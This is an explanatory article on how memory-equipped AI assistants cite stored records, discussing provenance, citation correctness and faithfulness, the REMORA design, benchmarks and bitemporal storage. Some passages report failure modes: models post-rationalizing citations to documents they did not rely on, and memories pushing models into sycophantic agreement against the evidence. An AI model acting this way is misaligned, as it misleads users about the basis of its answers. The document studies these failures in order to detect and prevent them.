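# How an AI assistant can cite the stored evidence behind its answers

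## What an assistant cites when it cites its evidence

An AI assistant with a memory is a program that keeps information from earlier conversations, documents and sensors and uses it to answer later questions. It is built around a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. The model alone keeps nothing between conversations, so engineers attach a store of records to it. Each record is a single item with its own identifier, such as an email, a calendar entry or a note that the user dislikes morning meetings. A citation links an answer, or part of one, to a record that the user can open.

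Web search engines cite pages too, but citations matter more when an assistant answers from a personal memory. Someone who doubts a claim about geography can look it up elsewhere. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a claim about what somebody said in the user's own kitchen has no outside check, and that users with memory loss cannot rely on their own recollection either.

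### From a stored record to an answer

REMORA, an assistant for such users, illustrates the whole process. With the speakers' consent, a phone or browser records conversation. Software transcribes the speech, works out who was talking and extracts items worth keeping, such as tasks, appointments and where someone put a document. Each item becomes a record with a pointer to the part of the transcript it came from. This half of the process can run slowly because nobody is waiting for it.

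The other half starts when the user asks something. The assistant searches the store and picks a few records, weighing recency, shared words, similar meaning and links between records. Software copies those records into the model's input next to the question, and the model generates an answer from them. The user gets the answer along with the conversation it came from and the time of that conversation. If no record supports an answer, the assistant should decline to give one, which researchers call abstention.

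The model receives only a few records because a long history takes a lot of computation to process and mixes old values with current ones. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested a selective memory on 210 questions about long chat histories. Using about 1% of the text, the memory matched the 74.8% accuracy of a model that received the entire history.

Retrieval-augmented generation, the general technique of finding records and copying them into the input, also works on web pages and company files. Memory requires further decisions, which *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists as what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. Those decisions affect citations because many systems summarize conversations and merge duplicates, so the record a user opens may be a paraphrase of a paraphrase. *REMORA* guards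 against this with its transcript pointers. The household assistant in *Your Home Remembers* (2026) shows the timestamped passages behind each answer on a tablet, so a family can compare the model's wording with what somebody said.

### An invented example: when to leave for the clinic

The following example is invented, with numbers that are easy to check. A user has a clinic appointment at 15:00 and asks the assistant when to leave. The store holds seven relevant records. An email from the clinic (E1) and a calendar entry (C1) both give the time as 15:00. Four trip records from the user's phone (T1 to T4) give journeys of 31, 34, 36 and 43 minutes, a mean of 36. The last record (K1) is a correction: the assistant used to allow 5 minutes for parking, the user objected, and the allowance is now 10. The departure time is therefore

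15:00 − 36 minutes − 10 minutes = 14:14.

Without the correction it would be 14:19. An answer with its citations could look like this:

> I suggest leaving at 14:14. Your appointment is at 15:00 (E1, C1). The drive averaged 36 minutes over four past trips, ranging from 31 to 43 (T1, T2, T3, T4). I allowed 10 minutes for parking instead of 5 because you corrected that earlier (K1).

The labels look alike, but they open records of different kinds of evidence, and a user needs something different from each kind.

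### Observations, time estimates and stored corrections

The email, the calendar entry and the trip records are observations, meaning records of what the assistant heard, read or sensed rather than conclusions it drew. The natural citation for an observation points to the exact place where the value appears, so the user can check it by looking there. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, use the term where-provenance for the database equivalent, the source location from which a query copied a value.

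Deciding what counts as an observation is harder. Islam and colleagues never let the assistant's own messages set a value in their memory system, because they regard these messages as guesses or intentions. Without such a rule, an assistant could say that a drive takes about 25 minutes, store that statement, and cite it a month later as evidence.

Conclusions about the user need the same care. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. The chat records her request, but anything the assistant concludes about her health or her relationship with her manager is a guess. Their research tool stores facts and guesses separately and traces every guess through the observations behind it to the original messages. A study of a companion agent, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion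 Support* (2026), recommends showing users the same separation when they view the agent's memory, and letting them edit entries and remove wrong assumptions.

The 36 minutes is a time estimate, meaning a stored or computed judgment of when something happened, how long it holds or how long it takes. No stored record contains this average, so the assistant has to cite all four trips and say that it averaged them. It should also give the spread of trip times, since a user who cannot risk being late may prefer to plan for 43 minutes and leave at 14:07. An estimate can mislead even when every record behind it is accurate. If all four trips were on Sunday mornings, they are a poor guide to a weekday afternoon, and the user can notice this only by opening the records.

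K1 is a stored correction, a record of the user telling the assistant that something it said or stored was wrong. Because a correction acts on another record, its citation has to show both the old value and the new one. The memory in *LEDGER* keeps both. When a user's statement changes a fact, the system closes the old entry, opens a new one, and keeps the source of each. This is called supersession, and it means the system stops using the old value in current answers but can still use it to answer questions about the past. In the clinic case, the user would see that the parking value was 5 minutes until they objected and has been 10 minutes since. A citation that showed only "parking: 10 minutes" would give the right number but hide the fact that the user had chosen it, perhaps for a different car park.

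### Correct, faithful, complete

A citation can fail in more than one way, and the failures call for different repairs.

A citation is correct if the cited record supports the statement it is attached to. Suppose the assistant writes that the drive takes 36 minutes on average and cites only T3. That trip did last 36 minutes, but one trip does not support an average. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document about Berlin's night-life that contains the word but nothing about capitals. Anyone who opens the record and reads it closely can see errors like these.

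Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on the cited record to produce the statement. Suppose the model took an appointment time of 15:00 from the calendar but cites an email that gives the same time. The citation is correct, so the user sees nothing wrong. If the clinic then moves the appointment and the user updates the email record, the assistant keeps answering 15:00 because it still relies on the old calendar entry. Cheney and colleagues describe a similar case in databases, where two queries return identical results but copy a company's name from different tables.

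Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one to a document that the system retrieved, that supports the statement, and that had a causal effect on the statement. By that definition, an incorrect citation can never be faithful. Treating support and causal effect separately helps with finding faults, since a model may well rely on a record and misread it.

Faithfulness is much harder to check than correctness. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, imagine a medical assistant that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then attaches a document that happens to agree, a case of post-rationalization. The printed answer is the same as if the model had used the document. They are right that one finished answer can't show whether it did, but their conclusion that researchers must look inside the model is a little too strong. One can also learn something by changing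 the calendar entry to 15:30, leaving the email alone and asking again.

Citation completeness means that the answer cites every record that shaped it. If the assistant leaves out K1, the user sees a 15:00 appointment and a 36-minute drive, which give a departure time of 14:24, and can't find or change the other ten minutes. Wallat and colleagues use a similar term, comprehensiveness, to mean that the citations cover the key points of the answer. An answer could meet that standard, with a label on every sentence, and still fail to cite a record that shaped it.

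Completeness is also hard to measure, because it requires knowing what the assistant read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared pages read with pages cited in about 14,000 answers from web search assistants in spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models read a median of ten pages and cited five. OpenAI's GPT-4o models had a median gap of zero between pages read and pages cited, but Strauss and colleagues attribute this to logs that seem to list only the pages the models cited. They also count every logged page as relevant, although a model can read a page and get nothing from it. An assistant could eliminate the gap by citing everything it retrieved, but its users would then waste time opening records that made no difference to the answer.

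### A list of records is not yet the reasoning

Even if all seven citations in the clinic answer are correct, faithful and complete, they do not determine the departure time. The same records give 14:14 with the mean of the four trips, 14:15 with the median of 35 minutes, and 14:07 with the longest trip.

Database theory has a ladder of answers to this problem. The lowest rung is lineage, a flat set of the records that contributed. Why-provenance, a step up, gives the separate groups of records that would each have been enough. How-provenance writes the combination as an algebraic expression, with addition for alternatives and multiplication for records used jointly. If one borrows that notation for the clinic answer, the result is

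(E1 + C1) × T1 × T2 × T3 × T4 × K1.

Unlike the flat list, the expression shows that either the email or the calendar entry would have been enough, whereas the trips and the correction were all needed. It still doesn't show that the assistant averaged the trips and subtracted the result. This matters little in a database, where anyone can read the query that combined the data. A language model leaves no such query, so the answer has to show the calculation.

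*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the links in an assistant's history by origin. The surrounding software logs some links as it runs, a person or a model infers others afterwards, and the model merely declares others. The paper rates declared links as the weakest, and a citation that the model writes is a declared link. A displayed calculation can be either logged or declared. If the assistant passes 15:00, 36 and 10 to a calculator, the log shows how it got 14:14. If the model simply writes out the sum, the user can check the arithmetic but cannot be sure that the model reached 14:14 that way.

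A retrieval log shows which records entered the model's input, but not how each one affected the output. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if an assistant retrieves the same number of records every time, its log of retrievals and successes cannot determine how much any single record contributed, however long the log grows.

Another part of the answer has no record at all. The model learned from its training text, not from the user's store, to subtract travel time from the time of an appointment. It might also use what it learned in training to fill a gap, for instance with a typical driving time for the city. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, show how little the wording of an answer reveals about its source. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document it was given says so or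 is irrelevant. When asked for its source, the model in their tests named the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second, but they do not claim that such reports are accurate in general.

Tracing a fact back to the training text is not yet a practical option. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes finding where a model learned something as an open research question. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found 18 studies that test whether a model can name sources for what it knows from training, and only three that change the model's design or training to make this possible. One of those approaches teaches the model to associate facts with document identifiers as it learns them. Until such an approach works at scale, an assistant does best to leave facts it knows from training uncited and mark them as general knowledge.

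### What different studies can find out

A system design such as *REMORA* can show that a program can carry a pointer from a transcript to an answer, but not whether the model used what the pointer refers to. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, can test whether the right record reaches the model and whether the answer is correct. Islam and colleagues score both. On coding histories they generated and held back for the final test, their memory system answered 91.1% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that received the full history.

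Testing whether a citation is faithful requires changing the model's internal state or its sources and observing the effect. Van Dort and Heuss run a model once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, swap parts of its internal state between the runs, and check whether it still starts to write a citation. Other researchers hide a source and measure how much the answer changes. In *OmniTrace* (2026), hiding the document passages that a separate tracing method had picked damaged the answer 1.7 times as much as hiding the ones the model itself had cited.

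Audits of deployed products, such as the one by Strauss and colleagues or a study of the source list in ChatGPT, can establish what companies show their users, but rarely why. Only experiments with people can show whether users open citations and use them to catch mistakes, or merely trust the answer more because the labels are there. Privacy research examines what the evidence reveals and to whom. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users judge 215 conclusions that software had drawn from their own chats, and the users were markedly less comfortable with advertisers using those conclusions than with the company that runs the assistant doing so. Citations also carry a simpler risk. A user who opens E1 to check the time puts an email from a clinic on the screen, where anyone nearby can read it.

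## Designs that tie an answer to recorded observations

REMORA, the assistant for people with memory loss, is a good case study because Jawaid and colleagues publish its record format, scoring formula and prompts. Readers can use these to follow an observation step by step from the recorded speech to a cited answer or a refusal.

### From speech to a stored record

A phone or browser uploads the audio and shows a recording sign the whole time. Background software marks each recording as created, uploaded, queued, processing, processed or failed. Transcription services sometimes time out, and without these labels a retry could skip the conversation or process it twice. If it were skipped, the user would wrongly believe the assistant had kept it. If it were processed twice, duplicate records would compete for places in search results.

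After transcription, the software cuts the text where the speaker or the topic changes. A language model keeps the segments that the user may need later: tasks, dates, conditional instructions, named people and objects, where someone put things, and decisions. It drops greetings and acknowledgments. If it drops something useful by mistake, the assistant can never cite it because no record exists.

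Each segment that survives becomes a record with seven fields.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| t | time of the utterance | ranking by recency |
| s | speaker label | questions about who said something |
| x | verbatim text of the segment | what the user reads when checking an answer |
| a | summary by the language model | what the assistant searches and answers from |
| e | embedding of the summary, a list of numbers that represents its meaning | search by meaning |
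| z | names, tags and task details | search by person or object |
| c | pointer to the source | the citation |

The record keeps both the verbatim text and the summary because they have different readers. With only the summary, a user who asked where an answer came from would have to trust the model's paraphrase. The record's only time field stores when something was mentioned, so the date of an appointment has to go in the task details.

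Wang and colleagues recommend storing more than this with each new memory, including the type of source, the author, the operation that turned the source into a record, a confidence level and the update history. REMORA tracks revisions elsewhere in its database, but none of its seven fields records the confidence level or the operation. A user therefore cannot tell from the record whether the model copied a date from the conversation or worked it out from "next Thursday".

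The weak part of this design is the pointer, which Jawaid and colleagues define as a link to the transcript segment. They acknowledge that their working system links a record only to the whole conversation, because the extraction step does not yet assign segments. Their test conversations run to about 600 words, so finding the right sentence takes little effort, but it would take much more in the transcript of an hour-long meeting.

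Assigning a source segment to a stored memory requires a rule. In *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a model picks the one message that establishes the whole memory. It picks a user's message if the user stated or explicitly endorsed the claim, and an assistant's message if the assistant came up with the claim and the user never endorsed it. If an assistant had stored its own guess about the length of a drive, and the user had never endorsed it, such a rule would trace the memory to the assistant's message.

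Some records need more than one source message. If someone mentions a Tuesday class in one conversation and its new building in another, a record that combines the two has two sources. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) looks for such cases by judging each memory twice, first against only the passages cited when a model wrote it and then against the wider history before it. A memory that fails the first test and passes the second is supported by the history, but its citation is incomplete. REMORA's single pointer to a segment, once it works, would be an incomplete citation for any record that draws on two conversations.

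Early versions of REMORA kept records, embeddings and relationships in three separate databases. If a deletion failed in one, the memory could still turn up in a search, so the developers moved everything into one database, where a single transaction removes a record, its embedding, its tags and all citations to it. They do not list the text of earlier answers among the items removed, and that text may repeat exactly what the user wanted to erase.

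### Finding the right records

REMORA ranks its records in several ways because people ask different kinds of questions about their past. "What was the tablet called?" depends on a rare name, which a search for matching words finds best. A question about "tablets" needs a search by meaning if the record contains "medicine" instead. "What task did Maaz assign me?" needs the link between a person and a record. "What did she say yesterday?" has almost no topic, only a speaker and a day.

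The software merges the ranked lists with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion. A record's score is the sum, over every list that contains it, of

1 / (60 + its rank in that list).

Suppose the record with the tablet's name ranks first by word matching and third by meaning. Its score is 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0164 + 0.0159 = 0.0323. The method uses ranks because the raw scores are on different scales, so adding them would not make sense.

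A record that only one signal ranks highly may not survive the merger, although Jawaid and colleagues write that it does. A record that comes first in one list and appears in no other scores 1/61, or 0.0164, while one that comes 50th in two lists scores 2/110, or 0.0182. With long lists, dozens of mediocre records could push the right one out of the few that reach the model.

The printed algorithm also differs from the text and the technical appendix, which describe rank fusion with no weights and no minimum score. The algorithm takes a weighted sum of the four raw scores and gives no answer if the highest sum is below a threshold.

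This discrepancy affects abstention. The record ranked first by meaning always gets 1/61, even if it is irrelevant to the question. A threshold on the merged score could therefore hardly separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The threshold would have to apply to a raw score, such as the similarity between question and record.

Jawaid and colleagues say the first improvement they would make is a minimum score, but it may stop working as the memory fills up. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) tested gates that let a memory through only if its score is high enough. A gate on plain similarity found the right conversation turn in 71% of trials when the store held 8 turns, 35% when it held 128 and 8% when it held 2,048, even with a threshold chosen for each size. The best of the four gates found it in only 37% of trials at the largest size. The tests covered memories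 that an assistant offers unasked, which need a strict gate. An assistant answering direct questions could use a looser one.

### Answering with a citation or declining

Under REMORA's rule for answers, the model must use only the retrieved records and include the pointers of the records it used. If it cannot do this, the assistant must report that the memory is not available. In the working system, this depends largely on the model following its instructions. The search nearly always returns something, so the model has to determine whether the records answer the question.

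The printed prompt instructs the model to stick to the records and to state when the answer is missing. It does not instruct the model to name the records it used. The algorithm attaches citations for the records "used by" the answer, but does not specify how the software identifies those records. This is a serious gap because citations are the main feature the system promises.

A second prompt then shortens the answer for a busy person. This step can add unsupported content because a language model does the shortening, although Jawaid and colleagues argue that it cannot, since it starts from text that already rests on the records. In the printed algorithm the check for support comes after the shortening, which is the safer order, but the check would miss an omission. If the record has "one tablet, but never with milk" and the shortened answer is "one tablet", the answer follows from the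 record but could still do harm.

Checking a citation involves two tests. The easier one is whether the cited identifier exists and was among the records the model received. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) calls a set of citations valid if it is not empty and every identifier in it passes this test. Ordinary software can run the test without a language model, but it catches only invented identifiers.

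Deciding whether the cited text supports the answer takes judgment. *MemMend* (2026) describes a system that looks up the original conversation turn behind each citation, so that it can judge the answer against what was said rather than a paraphrase. One stage then reviews the answer's factual premises and may replace the answer with an abstention, but it may not freely rewrite the facts. Because this stage will sometimes withhold a good answer, a further check can restore the earlier answer word for word if it finds support for it.

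*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) states the rule as a definition: an answer is "citation-locked" if each of its claims has a cited item that supports it. The system abstains if it cannot meet this standard. Read literally, the definition is too strict for the clinic example, because the four trip records support an average of 36 minutes only when taken together. The assistant would have to store the average as a separate item with pointers to the trips.

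REMORA shows the citation next to the answer, and one tap opens the evidence. Its designers believe that evidence three taps away is effectively useless, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What REMORA's own studies measured

Jawaid and colleagues ran a survey, a small pilot and a test of speech recognition. Of the 50 people surveyed, 46 said they forget important points from conversations at least sometimes, and 35 said this causes them problems at least sometimes. The question about forgetting offered only "never", "sometimes" and "always", so almost anyone would choose "sometimes". When asked about an assistant that listens with consent, 32 answered "yes" or "maybe", and 46 were at least slightly concerned about privacy.

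The researchers conclude from this that privacy limits adoption more than accuracy does. The survey cannot really support the comparison, because respondents rated their concern about privacy but not about accuracy, and the open-ended question about their main concerns came after the one on privacy.

The pilot had ten participants with self-reported memory difficulty. Each took part in short scripted conversations and later asked the assistant for details, including one that nobody had mentioned. The assistant usually found the right memory when the question was direct, and short answers were easier to use. Background noise, overlapping speech and questions worded differently from the record caused problems. The reported results do not include how often the assistant correctly declined to answer the question about the unmentioned detail.

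The speech test is the most informative of the three. It used public recordings with known transcripts and measured wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Condition | All errors | Wrong words | Missing words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear read speech | 5.70% | 5.36% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Same speech, heavy noise | 10.58% | 9.85% | 0.27% | 0.46% |
| Same speech, light echo | 10.03% | 9.31% | 0.33% | 0.40% |
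| Harder speakers and recordings | 12.33% | 11.29% | 0.40% | 0.64% |

Noise nearly doubled the errors, almost all of which were wrong words. These are harder for a reader to notice than gaps because the transcript still reads smoothly. The exact figures are uncertain because the team transcribed only 8,171 of 19,175 planned clips, taken in consecutive blocks rather than at random. The team also has no usable error rate for the mix of Urdu and English spoken in Karachi, where it plans to deploy REMORA. A Hindi–English test gave a 77% error rate, but much of that was because the software wrote in Latin letters and the reference transcript used Devanagari.

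A citation can thus point correctly to a record that is itself wrong. Suppose a doctor says "fifteen" and the software transcribes it as "fifty". The assistant answers "fifty", cites the record, and passes every check described so far. Jawaid and colleagues regard the verbatim text as the user's defense against such errors, but that text is the transcript, which contains the same wrong word. A user can check a summary against the transcript but would need the audio to check the transcript itself, and the record's pointer leads to the transcript, not the audio.

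The team has not yet measured retrieval, grounding (whether the retrieved records support the answers), abstention or response time. To measure them, it has built a test of 25 conversations with 250 questions, 70 of which have no answer in the conversation. Without these unanswerable questions, a system that always answers would do well. The team plans to count unsupported answers separately from refusals when support existed.

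While constructing the questions, the researchers found that for 24 of the 36 meant to depend on time, a search by meaning alone ranked the right segment among its top three, because a short conversation has few other segments to choose from. They had to add decoys, and other memory benchmarks may have the same unnoticed flaw.

A design paper can show that the parts fit together, for example that one transaction can delete a record along with its citations. Readers can also check its logic and find gaps such as the missing threshold. The paper can't show how often the citations are right, or whether a system that cites correctly gives good answers.

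*Personal Agents and Conversational Memory* (An and Gentile, 2026) describes a system that retrieves information a user can trace to a source message, but answers most questions incorrectly. The system turns a user's messages into a graph of facts, links every extracted entity to its source message, and answers questions by running a formal query on the graph. On a standard test of long chat histories, it answered 11% of questions correctly, while the same language model reading the whole history got 32.6%. When both had only the relevant conversations, the system scored 15.6% and the model reading the text scored 76.4%. The graph contained the right answer far more often than the system gave it, but the model kept translating questions into the wrong queries.

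### Citation precision and recall

Two widely known measures of citation quality come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. A system must answer its 3,000 questions and cite passages from Wikipedia or the web.

Citation recall is the share of statements supported by the passages they cite. A statement scores 1 if its cited passages, read together, support it, and 0 if they do not or if it cites nothing.

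Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation scores 0 if its statement failed on recall. It also scores 0 if the cited passage does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement just as well without it. These checks use a separate language model trained to classify whether one text follows from another.

A faulty version of the clinic answer shows how the scores work.

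| Statement | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appointment is at 15:00. | E1, C1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| The drive averages 36 minutes. | T3 | 0 | 0 |
| The parking allowance is 10 minutes. | K1, T2 | 1 | 1, 0 |

Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/5 (60%). The email and the calendar entry both count as relevant, although either would be enough alone, because Gao and colleagues accept that readers may want a second source. The trip record T2 does not count because it contains nothing about parking and K1 is enough without it.

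Both measures concern citation correctness. Despite its name, citation recall does not measure completeness, because it can reach 100% with K1 uncited if the answer never mentions parking.

On one set of factual questions in the original tests, ChatGPT reached 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision, and GPT-4 reached 68.5% and 75.6%. Those models are long obsolete, but one comparison still matters for anyone designing a memory. The model answered without seeing any passages, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. The answers were nearly as accurate as when the model saw the passages first (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell to 26.7%, which means the attached passages often failed to support the statements.

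In the second comparison, the model received ten summaries instead of five full passages. Accuracy rose to 43.3%, while citation recall fell to 68.9% and citation precision to 61.8%. REMORA's model also answers from summaries while the user checks the verbatim text, so its citation recall and precision may fall similarly.

A system can also get an almost perfect citation score just by copying out the top passage and citing it, so Gao and colleagues score fluency and accuracy as well.

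Tests of personal memory can use a simpler method if annotators have marked which conversation turns answer each question. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* uses precision and recall to measure the overlap between the cited turns and the marked ones. An answer about the average drive that cites only T3, one of the four marked turns, has a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/4. This kind of recall reveals missing citations, at least among the turns the annotators marked.

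The same paper counts an answer as "citation-grounded" if all its citations are valid and at least one is to a marked turn. The answer that cites only T3 would pass, so the rate of grounded answers can be high even when many answers have incomplete citations.

### Results on personal memory

In *According to Me*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer one of the more realistic tests. They collected about four years of personal data with the contributors' consent and anonymized it, leaving 6,741 emails, 3,759 photos and 533 videos. Annotators wrote 1,038 questions and marked the items needed to answer each one.

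The best complete system scored 51.0 out of 100 on the main set, and its search placed 68.7% of the needed items among the top ten. No system scored above 17.6 on a hard set, whose questions need about six items on average. However, the hard set has only 25 questions, so each is worth four points, and the systems used a small open model to write their answers.

Stronger models scored much higher when given exactly the right items. Under this condition, GPT-5 scored 85.3 on the main set and 74.7 on the hard one. Poor retrieval thus explains much of the failure, but not all of it. *UTILMEM* (2026), a benchmark with 1,717 tasks, and *MemTrace* (2026) also report that systems often go wrong even when the relevant evidence is available to them.

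Retrieval can also find only part of the evidence, which is harder for a user to spot. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) describes a question about how long a camera accessory took to arrive. The user had mentioned ordering it on February 5 and receiving it on February 10. Two search methods found the order but missed the arrival, and the answer was wrong. A third found both, and the answer was five days. A citation to the order would have looked relevant in all three cases.

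Mei and colleagues multiply the answer's score by the share of needed items that the search found, which lowers the best system's score from 51.0 to 48.6. The combined score still doesn't test citations, because the model is prompted to return only the answer, without identifiers, unless the question asks for a list of items. A model that ignored a retrieved email and guessed correctly would get full credit.

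The benchmark is also a poor test of abstention because few of its 1,038 questions are unanswerable. (The paper gives their number as 25 and their share as 0.3%, which cannot both be right.) For this reason, Jawaid and colleagues made 28% of their own questions unanswerable.

Mei and colleagues stored the same information either as a prose description or in labeled fields such as time, place and names. When given the right items, their small model scored 70.0 with prose and 77.8 with fields. Search also improved with fields. Separate fields like REMORA's may therefore help the model as well as the user, although Mei and colleagues did not test REMORA's format.

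In one of their error cases, GPT-5 was asked what the user paid for hotels in Portugal. It added €408 and €445.26 from earlier booking records and answered €853.26, although it also had a later invoice that brought the correct total to €842.97. Citations to the bookings would have pointed to real, relevant records without revealing that they were out of date. Wang and colleagues found that none of the memory systems they reviewed fully handles conflicts between records.

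In the other case, GPT-5 named the wrong restaurant because a photo had the wrong location tag. Another photo, taken within minutes at the same meal, had the right one. The record itself was wrong, as with a misheard word, so a user who opened only the cited photo would have seen a tag that matched the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues cataloged 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain from source to final answer. Most measure one or two links, on the assumption that the others hold.

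### A support trace that the user never sees

REMORA gives the user a citation that may not have passed a reliable check. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) checks the support for its answer in some detail but doesn't show the user the result.

One design is meant to stop memories from making an assistant sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user against the evidence. Even accurate and relevant memories can have this effect. In a preliminary test, a model's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3% when it was given only such memories. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of those wrong answers followed the memory. In such a case, a citation could be correct and faithful even though using the record made the answer worse.

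Before it answers, MemAdapter writes an instruction for each memory that specifies what the memory may influence. For example, if a record shows that the user is a cardiologist, the system may use that fact to explain a new guideline in technical terms, but not to justify choosing treatment A, which the user prefers, when the patient's data favor treatment B.

The model generates a support trace along with the answer. For each major part of the answer, the trace names the source, the role that part plays and the instruction that applies. The system verifies that every source exists and supports its part, and that the answer uses no memory beyond its permitted role. The user then receives the answer without the trace.

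The trace includes a record's role in the answer, which REMORA's citations leave out. A plain citation to the cardiologist record would look the same whether the record had changed the vocabulary or the treatment. If a trace listed the record's role as "choice of terms", the user could see which it had changed and object.

The model writes the trace, so the link it gives between an answer and its sources is only the model's claim. The system checks whether each source supports the answer, but not whether the model relied on it. Ning and colleagues report better results for the whole system on three benchmarks, but they set out to isolate the effects of only the two earlier stages, so it is unclear how much the trace contributes. It is also unclear whether users would read it.

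## Designs that record and show estimates of time

Each REMORA record has a single time field, which stores when somebody spoke. That is enough to answer "What did she say yesterday?", but people also want to know when something happened, whether it is still true, and how long something will take. These questions need different evidence. A record may contain the date of an event, or the assistant may have to work out the date from a record. Whether a fact still holds depends on everything the assistant has learned since. A duration, like the 36-minute drive to the clinic, usually comes from a calculation over several records.

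### Four times in one sentence

If a user says "We moved last Tuesday" on Friday, June 12, 2026, and the assistant's software processes the recording overnight, that sentence involves four different times.

| Time | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention time | Friday, June 12 | When did I tell you? |
| Occurrence time | Tuesday, June 9 | When did we move? |
| Valid time | from June 9, with no known end | Where did we live on a given date? |
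| Recording time | Saturday, June 13 | Since when has this been in the assistant's memory? |

Merging two of these times leads to wrong answers. If the assistant uses the mention time as the date of the move, it will give the old address when the user asks where they were living on Wednesday. If it uses the occurrence time as the valid time, the new address holds for only one day, and the assistant has no address for the user from June 10.

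Merging valid time with recording time is harder to notice. Suppose a new address was valid from June 9 but did not enter the assistant's memory until Saturday, June 13, and the assistant sent a courier to the old address on Thursday, June 11. Anyone who investigates later will find that the new address was valid from June 9 and conclude that the assistant ignored it.

With files, the gaps can be much wider. In *Time and Space*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a memory for personal messages, photos and documents that stores event time, valid time and recording time separately. Their examples include a ticket bought on January 26 for a journey on January 28, and a photo from 2023 imported in 2024.

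### Turning "last Tuesday" into a date

In the example, "June 9" is a time estimate, not an observation, because nobody said it and the assistant has to work it out from the phrase and the mention time. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that "on Tuesday" doesn't help order events unless one knows which week the speaker means. It also cites an experiment in which Sun and colleagues replaced the exact dates in biographies with relative ones, and both people and most models got worse at putting the events in order.

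*DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, has sensible rules for converting time phrases to calendar dates. If a phrase can be reliably converted using the date of the conversation, the record must include the calendar date, which can go in parentheses after the original words. A vague phrase such as "a while back" may stay as it is, and the writer must never invent a date. Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, describes a stricter memory system that discards any date vaguer than a year, on the grounds that a wrong date is worse than none.

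Citations are better when they keep the user's original words beside the converted date. Some people who say "last Tuesday" on Friday, June 12, mean June 2, not June 9. If the assistant records June 9, a user who sees "last Tuesday (June 9)" can catch the mistake, whereas "June 9" alone looks like something they said. Ordinary date arithmetic should do the conversion where possible, since *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' grasp of time relative to "now" is fragile beyond the near term.

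### Storage with two clocks

Database designers call a store bitemporal if it records both when each fact was true and when it was stored. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, Niksarli and Baheti (2026) describe one they built for an assistant. Each version of a memory has two intervals, one for each of these times, and an update adds a version instead of overwriting the old one.

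The intervals are half-open: they include their start and exclude their end. In the usual notation, the old address is valid for [March 1, 2021, June 9, 2026) and the new one for [June 9, 2026, open), so June 9 belongs only to the new address. If both intervals included their end points, a question about that day would return both addresses.

After the assistant processes the remark about the move, a correct bitemporal store contains three rows.

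| Address | Valid time | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| Old | [March 1, 2021, open) | [March 2, 2021, June 13, 2026) |
| Old | [March 1, 2021, June 9, 2026) | [June 13, 2026, open) |
| New | [June 9, 2026, open) | [June 13, 2026, open) |

A query gives two dates, one for each clock, and returns the rows whose intervals contain them:

valid from ≤ date in the world < valid to, and
recorded from ≤ date in the memory < recorded to.

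Entering June 11 and June 20 shows where the user lived on June 11, according to the memory on June 20. Only the third row matches, so the answer is the new address. Entering June 11 for both dates shows what the assistant had on file when it sent the courier. That query matches only the first row, which explains why the assistant used the old address. Rajah, whose system also has both clocks, writes that the second kind of query "reconstructs a past answer rather than a past world".

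A user who inspects an old answer needs that second query, but it returns only the records that were available at the time. The search may have retrieved only some of them, and the company may have replaced the model since. A full reconstruction would also require the retrieval log and the model version.

As Niksarli and Baheti describe it, their update step leaves out the second row. It ends the old version's recording time but not its valid time, then adds the new version. Without the second row, a query about June 1 according to today's memory would find nothing. Their tool for questions about the past checks only valid time, so a query about June 20 would return both addresses.

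For Cheng and colleagues, the open end of the third row means "still true as far as known". It describes what is in the memory, and the fact itself may have changed since. In their invented example, a hospital slip shows that the user accompanied a patient on January 12. When the user asks where they were on January 27, the assistant should report what the slip shows for January 12 and decline to answer for the later date. Similarly, an answer that uses the new address could add "as of June 12", the last time anyone mentioned it.

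Records that arrive late cause another problem. If the user scans the old lease in August, a rule of using the most recently added record would bring back the old address. Cheng and colleagues use the date of arrival only to break ties, never as evidence that a record is a correction. When two records conflict, the assistant uses the one with stronger provenance, or asks the user if neither is stronger. Rajah lets later documents override earlier ones, but the operator supplies the order, such as order of publication. More simply, *LEDGER* gives a late report the date of the message that contained it.

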